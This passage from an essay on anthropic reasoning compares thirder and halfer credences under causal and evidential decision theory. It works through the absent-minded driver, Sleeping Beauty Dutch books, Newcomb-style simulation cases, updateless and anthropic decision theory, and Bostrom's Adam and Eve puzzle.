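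Taking the other choice as given can also make more than one policy stable. Suppose someone wakes twice, with no memory of the other waking, and presses a left or right button each time. She gets 2 if she presses left both times, 1 if she presses right both times, and nothing otherwise. If she expects to press right at the other waking, she should press right now. Pressing right is therefore stable, although she would have chosen left in advance. Aumann and colleagues accept that an absent-minded agent can coordinate only at the planning stage. This sensibly describes what she can control, but it means she needs a plan made in advance as well as the calculation at each waking.

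### Credences and decision rules have to match

The driver values the trip at 4/3 in the bar and at 1.6 at a junction. Adam Grove and Joseph Halpern pointed out that he would consider 4/3 a fair offer to call off the trip before he set out, but would refuse it at the first junction, even though he had known he would reach that junction. In *The Forgetful Passenger* (1997), Aumann, Hart and Perry say that absent-mindedness can change probabilities even without new information.

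We can see where the extra value comes from by counting. In 900 trips, the driver takes the first exit 300 times, gets home 200 times and reaches the motel 400 times. He collects 1,200 in total, or 4/3 per trip. But every trip that earns him anything goes through two junctions, so if he averages over the 1,500 junctions instead, he counts each payoff twice and gets 2,400/1,500, or 1.6.

Counting junctions gives the driver the credences of a thirder. A halfer would instead divide the probability of each trip among the junctions on it, which makes his credence that he is at the first junction 2/3 and leaves the value of the trip at 4/3. We have to look at what each of them would do before concluding that the halfer is right.

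Beauty's case is simpler. Suppose that at each waking, the experimenters offer her a bet that wins *g* if the coin landed heads and loses *l* if it landed tails. If she always accepts, she wins *g* half the time and loses 2*l* the other half, so ex ante the bet is good if *g* is more than 2*l*. At a waking, she counts only the current bet under CDT, while under EDT she also counts the bet at the other waking, because if she accepts now, she almost certainly accepts then too. The table gives her calculation under each combination, and the probability of continuing that the driver would settle on if he reasoned the same way.

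| Credences and decision rule | Value to Beauty of accepting | She accepts if | Driver continues with probability | Ex ante value of his trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thirder, CDT | g/3 − 2l/3 | g > 2l | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Halfer, EDT | g/2 − 2l/2 | g > 2l | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Halfer, CDT | g/2 − l/2 | g > l | 0.74 | 1.32 |
| Thirder, EDT | g/3 − 4l/3 | g > 4l | 0.53 | 1.28 |

A thirder gives tails more credence because it involves an extra waking. An evidential decision theorist counts more money as at stake on tails for the same reason. Either adjustment alone gives the ex ante answer, but making both counts the extra waking twice, and making neither leaves it out. The errors grow with the number of wakings. If Beauty wakes 100 times on tails, she should require *g* to be more than 100*l*. A halfer who follows CDT still requires only more than *l*, and a thirder who follows EDT requires more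 than 10,000*l*.

So we can't infer Beauty's credence from the bets she accepts unless we also know how she makes decisions. If she accepts this bet exactly when *g* exceeds 2*l*, she could be a thirder or a halfer.

### Dutch books

A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that an agent would accept one by one but that together guarantee her a loss. Christopher Hitchcock used one in 2004 to argue against the halfers. On Sunday, Beauty can bet 15 on tails at even odds, and at each waking she can bet 10 on heads at even odds. If her credence in heads is always 1/2, each bet looks fair to her, and a tiny extra payment would make her accept it. If the coin lands heads, she loses 15 and wins 10, and if it lands tails, she wins 15 and loses 10 twice. Either way, she loses 5 overall, apart from the extra payments.

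R. A. Briggs replied in *Putting a Value on Beauty* (2010) that this works only on a halfer who follows CDT. As Zhang recounts the argument, a halfer who follows EDT knows that if she accepts now, she will lose 20 on tails, not 10, so she refuses. Briggs also constructed a Dutch book against thirders who follow EDT. The Sunday bet pays Beauty 15 on heads and loses her 15 on tails, and the bet at each waking loses her 20 on heads and pays her 5 on tails. A thirder who follows EDT expects to win 5 twice on tails, so she values the waking bet at −20/3 + (2/3 × 10) = 0. A tiny extra payment again persuades her to accept, and she too loses 5 however the coin lands.

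Zhang concludes that Beauty should be a halfer, because CDT is the wrong rule for her situation. One of his reasons is that CDT normally applies when the things that matter have already happened, but on Monday Beauty hasn't yet decided what to do on Tuesday. This isn't convincing, because CDT depends on whether her present choice affects the other one, and the drug ensures that it doesn't. Zhang also says that a Beauty who follows CDT could foresee the loss and refuse to take part. She could, but only by judging the situation ex ante, which her rule for choosing at each waking doesn't do. A thirder who follows CDT can take part and refuse the bad bet when it comes.

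Vincent Conitzer's *A Dutch Book Against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (2015) creates a problem for EDT whichever credence Beauty has. A small change to Titelbaum's coloured paper makes the wakings look different without giving her a reason to decide differently. Beauty now wakes on both days however the coin lands. On tails, she sees red paper on one day and blue on the other. On heads, she sees grey on one day and either red or blue, chosen at random, on the other. The experimenters offer her a bet only when the paper is red or blue.

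If she sees red, her credence in heads should be 1/3. SSA (with her wakings as the reference class), SIA and the compartmentalized rule all give this answer, because she wakes twice in every case and one of the three equally likely possibilities that include red has heads. She is then offered a bet that loses 19 on heads and wins 5 on tails. Red and blue are symmetric, so accepting on red is strong evidence that she also accepts on blue. EDT therefore counts two wins of 5 on tails and values the bet at −19/3 + (2/3 × 10), or 1/3, so she accepts. She had already accepted a bet on Sunday that wins 16 on heads and loses 15 on tails, so in total she loses 3 on heads and 5 on tails. Under CDT, the waking bet is worth −3, so she would refuse it.

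Halfers therefore can't always rely on EDT to protect them. It matched the ex ante answer in the original case because a halfer ignores the number of wakings when she sets her credence. Here, her credence after seeing the colour already reflects the extra chance of seeing red on tails, and using EDT counts that chance again. She could avoid this by denying that her choice on seeing red is evidence about her choice on seeing blue. But then she would also have to deny that an identical twin's choice is evidence about hers when their shoes are different colours, which few evidential decision theorists would want to do.

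*Sleeping Kelly* objects to all of these arguments because they assume that Beauty maximises her expected winnings. If she repeated the experiment many times and staked her whole fortune whenever a bet had a positive expected value, she would eventually go bankrupt. The paper instead has her maximise the long-run growth of her wealth, a goal known as the *Kelly criterion*. Suppose she can bet a fraction *b* of her money on tails at even odds each time she wakes. One run with heads and one with tails would together multiply her wealth by

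(1 − b)(1 + b)²,

which is highest when *b* is 1/3. A thirder who looks at a single waking also chooses 1/3, because she maximises ⅓ log(1 − b) + ⅔ log(1 + b), which is the logarithm of the same expression divided by three. A halfer who does this sees a fair coin at even odds and bets nothing.

The halfer is still open to a Dutch book. Suppose the Sunday bet doubles her wealth on tails and multiplies it by 0.66 on heads. Each waking bet multiplies it by 1.5 on heads and 0.67 on tails. She expects each bet to make her wealth grow, because 2 × 0.66 and 1.5 × 0.67 are both more than 1. But if she accepts them all, her wealth shrinks to 0.99 of its starting value if the coin lands heads and about 0.90 if it lands tails. The paper proves that a thirder who accepts only bets she expects to make her wealth grow can never suffer a sure loss of this kind.

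This corrects a careless treatment of money, but it doesn't settle which credence Beauty should have. The calculation treats each waking's bet separately, as CDT does. If a halfer also counted the bet at the other waking, she would maximise the ex ante expression and bet 1/3 as well, while a thirder who did so would bet 3/5. The pattern is the same as in the table, with logarithms of wealth in place of winnings.

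### When a predictor may be simulating the agent

Radford Neal and others have suggested that someone facing Newcomb's problem should also be unsure whether she is the real agent or a simulation. The predictor might simulate her to predict her choice reliably, and the simulation would also face two boxes. If she is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real box. If she is the real agent, taking one box costs her $1,000. With a credence of 1/2 in each, taking one box is worth $499,500 more than taking both under causal decision theory.

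Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, ask how far this idea extends. In one of their examples, a predictor that is right only 75% of the time tosses a coin. On heads, it fills the opaque box at random. On tails, it simulates the agent and fills the box only if the simulation takes one box. The agent therefore faces the choice once on heads and twice on tails, as Beauty does.

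Let the prize in the opaque box be *M*, with $1,000 in the clear box as usual. Ex ante, a policy of taking one box is worth 0.75M and a policy of taking both is worth 0.25M + $1,000, so one box is better if *M* is more than $2,000. A thirder has credence 1/3 in being the simulation, so for her the advantage of taking one box under CDT is

M/3 − (2/3 × $1,000),

which is also positive when *M* is more than $2,000. A halfer's credence in being the simulation is only 1/4, so for her the advantage is M/4 − $750, and she needs *M* to be more than $3,000. If the prize is $2,500, she takes both boxes, although this policy is worth $1,625 ex ante and taking one box is worth $1,875.

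The halfer's answer also depends on how the predictor makes its mistakes. Suppose it always simulates the agent, then tosses the coin to decide whether to ignore the result and fill the box at random. It is still right 75% of the time. There are now two copies however the coin lands, so halfers and thirders agree that she has a 1/2 chance of being the simulation. The simulation's choice affects the box only half of the time, so the advantage is M/4 − $500, and she needs $2,000 on either view. A thirder makes the same decision with both predictors, as she should if all that matters is how the prediction depends on her choice.

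These calculations assume that a simulated agent cares about how much money the real one gets. If she cared only about herself, and the predictor switched her off as soon as she had chosen, she would have no reason to take one box. A predictor also may not need to simulate anyone. Cooper and colleagues suggest that if something is sure to act exactly as the agent does, perhaps she should treat it as a copy of herself, whatever it is made of.

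They then generalise this to *dependants*, which are any parts of the world whose behaviour depends on the agent's policy. They look for policies that are *ratifiable*, meaning that if the agent expects to follow the policy, CDT doesn't favour any other action. Piccione and Rubinstein had already shown that when all the dependants are exact copies, the best ex ante policy is always ratifiable with thirder credences. Cooper and colleagues prove that the best ex ante policy is also ratifiable with other dependants, provided that their behaviour changes smoothly with the agent's policy. For this to hold, the agent's credence in being a given dependant has to reflect how often that dependant acts and how strongly its behaviour responds to the agent's policy.

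For example, Dorothea and her twin Theodora play a prisoner's dilemma, in which Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 if only she defects and nothing if only Theodora does. Theodora decides twice, with no memory in between, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea thinks that if she herself cooperates with probability *p*, Theodora will cooperate at each waking with probability

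1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

Suppose Theodora runs three simulations of Dorothea at each waking, then copies the majority with probability 5/6 and does the opposite with probability 1/6. There are then six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so Dorothea has credence 1/7 in being the real one. Given these credences, three policies are ratifiable: always defecting, cooperating with probability 0.36, and cooperating with probability 0.88. The last is the best ex ante, with a value of about 2.19, compared with 2.08 for always defecting.

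But cooperating with probability 0.36 is the worst policy, worth only about 1.68. It is ratifiable because the theorem requires only that a small shift towards another action would bring no first-order improvement, which can be true at a minimum as well as at a maximum. So the theorem shows that CDT can approve of the best policy, but not that CDT will lead an agent to it. The agent would still need a way to choose among the ratifiable policies, such as comparing their ex ante values.

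Even with this method, the best policy may not be ratifiable if a dependant's behaviour jumps, as when a predictor leaves the box empty if there is any chance that the agent will take both. Cooper and colleagues prove that in some such cases, no theory of self-locating belief can fix this if it gives some credence to being each exact copy that might exist and none to being in situations that can't occur. They also show that the method needs dependants to randomise independently each time they act.

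The theory also requires strange beliefs. Even if Dorothea can see that she is not Theodora, perhaps because they are wearing different shoes, she has to give some credence to being inside Theodora's decision. Cooper and colleagues therefore allow credence in places that don't match the agent's observations. The credences aren't unique, since the agent facing the 75% predictor can have credence 1/3 in being a simulation whose choice is decisive, or 1/2 in being one whose choice matters half of the time. These seem less like beliefs about where the agent is than a way of getting CDT to give the right answer.

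"Right" here also means best given the evidence a policy provides about its dependants. If the predictor based its prediction on the agent's genes, a causal decision theorist planning at any time after her birth would still want to take both boxes, because her plan couldn't change the prediction. She could therefore accept every theorem in the paper but reject its standard for a good policy.

### Choosing a policy without locating oneself

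An agent who judges her credences by whether they lead to the best ex ante policy could instead follow that policy directly. This is the idea behind *updateless decision theory*, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. In a post also called *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Dai represents the driver's situation as a short program. The program calls the driver's decision procedure at the first junction and, if he continues, again at the second. Each time, it supplies a random input, and the procedure returns "exit" or "continue". The driver works out the average payoff for each way of assigning outputs to inputs, and finds that he should exit on a third of the inputs. He does the same calculation at either junction, without having to consider which one he is at.

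Dai prefers this to the method of Aumann and colleagues because it is simpler, doesn't allow inferior policies, and gives an answer even if the driver can't randomise. It also avoids Conitzer's Dutch book, because Beauty evaluates a policy for red and blue paper together and finds that accepting the waking bet loses 4.5 on average.

However, Dai conceded in the comments that because the theory doesn't use the probability of being at a particular junction, "epistemically it doesn't seem very satisfying". A driver who wonders whether he has already passed his exit is asking a reasonable question, even if he doesn't need the answer. The theory also requires the agent to judge policies by credences from before she had her evidence, and it isn't always clear how far back to go.

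Another drawback of updateless decision theory is that an agent may have to act against her own interests as she now sees them. In *counterfactual mugging*, a reliable predictor tosses a coin and asks you for $100 if it lands tails. If it lands heads, the predictor gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950. But suppose you learn about the arrangement only after the coin has landed tails. Paying will now get you nothing, but according to updateless decision theory you should still pay. Defenders reply that agents who pay do better on average over both outcomes. That is true, and it is a reason to wish you had been committed to paying, but people disagree about whether it is also a reason to pay now.

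Stuart Armstrong developed a related approach in *Anthropic Decision Theory for Self-Locating Beliefs* (2017). An agent keeps the ordinary probability of each world and chooses as if she controlled every decision linked to her own. What she should do depends on whom she cares about. Suppose one person is created if a fair coin lands heads and two identical people if it lands tails, and each is offered Beauty's bet. If they all want to maximise everyone's total winnings, they should accept when *g* is more than 2*l*. If they care about average winnings, they should accept when *g* is more than *l*, because the average loss on tails is only *l*.

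People who care about the total therefore bet like thirders, and people who care about the average bet like halfers who follow CDT, but both groups agree that heads has probability 1/2. This may explain some of the disagreement about the presumptuous philosopher. He could bet heavily on the larger universe because more people would benefit there if he was right, without thinking it more likely to exist.

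Armstrong's approach has a drawback similar to Dai's. It determines how the two people on tails should bet, but not how confident each should be that there is someone else. It also requires specifying which decisions are linked. This is easy for exact copies, but for people who only think alike it raises the same question as EDT about how much one person's choice is evidence of another's.

### Adam, Eve and the wounded deer

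*The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe* (Bostrom, 2001) uses the Garden of Eden to show how strange SSA's consequences can be when an agent's choices determine how many people will exist. Adam and Eve know that they are the first two people, and that if they have a child, billions of descendants will follow. Adam wants to eat venison without hunting, so he and Eve firmly resolve to have a child unless a wounded deer limps past their cave, and he then waits for the deer.

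Suppose a wounded deer has a one-in-10,000 chance of appearing, and that there will be two billion people in total if it doesn't. If the deer comes, Adam and Eve are the only people who ever live, so a randomly selected person is certain to be one of the first two. If it doesn't, the chance of being one of the first two is one in a billion. By SSA, with everyone in the reference class, the odds in favour of the deer are therefore

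(1/10,000) ÷ (1/1,000,000,000) = 100,000 to 1,

ignoring the tiny difference between 0.9999 and 1. Adam should be almost certain that the deer is on its way. Bostrom adds a version in which the event is already in the past. Adam shuffles a pack of cards, and Eve, who hasn't touched it, then proposes that they resolve to have a child unless the top card is the queen of spades. Now they seem able to influence how the cards fell before they made their plan.

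Bostrom replied that SSA doesn't really give them such powers. Even if Adam should expect the deer, it doesn't follow that his resolution would *cause* it to come, or that it would have stayed away if he had resolved something else. This removes a causal decision theorist's reason for making the plan. Someone who follows EDT still has a reason to make it, because the plan is strong evidence that the deer will come. And even for the causal decision theorist, Bostrom's reply leaves Adam nearly certain that an unlikely event is about to happen, which is itself hard to believe.

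The ways of avoiding the doomsday argument's conclusion also remove Adam's odd belief. Under SIA, his credence that the deer will appear stays at one in 10,000. Someone who wants to keep SSA can instead narrow the reference class. Bostrom later argued that Adam's reference class doesn't have to include the experiences of his distant descendants, because they know they are not the first people. But a defender of SSA then has to explain why the class should be narrow here and wider elsewhere.

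An ex ante comparison counts heavily against Adam's confidence that the deer will come. If he makes the same plan in 10,000 Edens, the deer comes in about one of them and he goes hungry in the other 9,999, so he does no better than he would without a plan. A defender of SSA can answer that Adam is a very unusual person in those other Edens, since nearly everyone else is born much later. But Adam already knows that he is Adam, and he wants to know whether the deer will come to someone in his position.

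On Armstrong's approach, Adam can't summon the deer either, though he might still bet on it. Suppose he cares about the average welfare of everyone who ever lives, and someone offers him a bet that pays him if the deer comes. A benefit to Adam raises the average by half of that benefit if only two people ever live, but by one two-billionth of it if two billion do. A loss on the bet therefore hardly matters to him, and he would accept odds that seem to make sense only for someone nearly certain that the deer will come. He would still believe that the deer almost certainly won't appear, and he should still go out and hunt.
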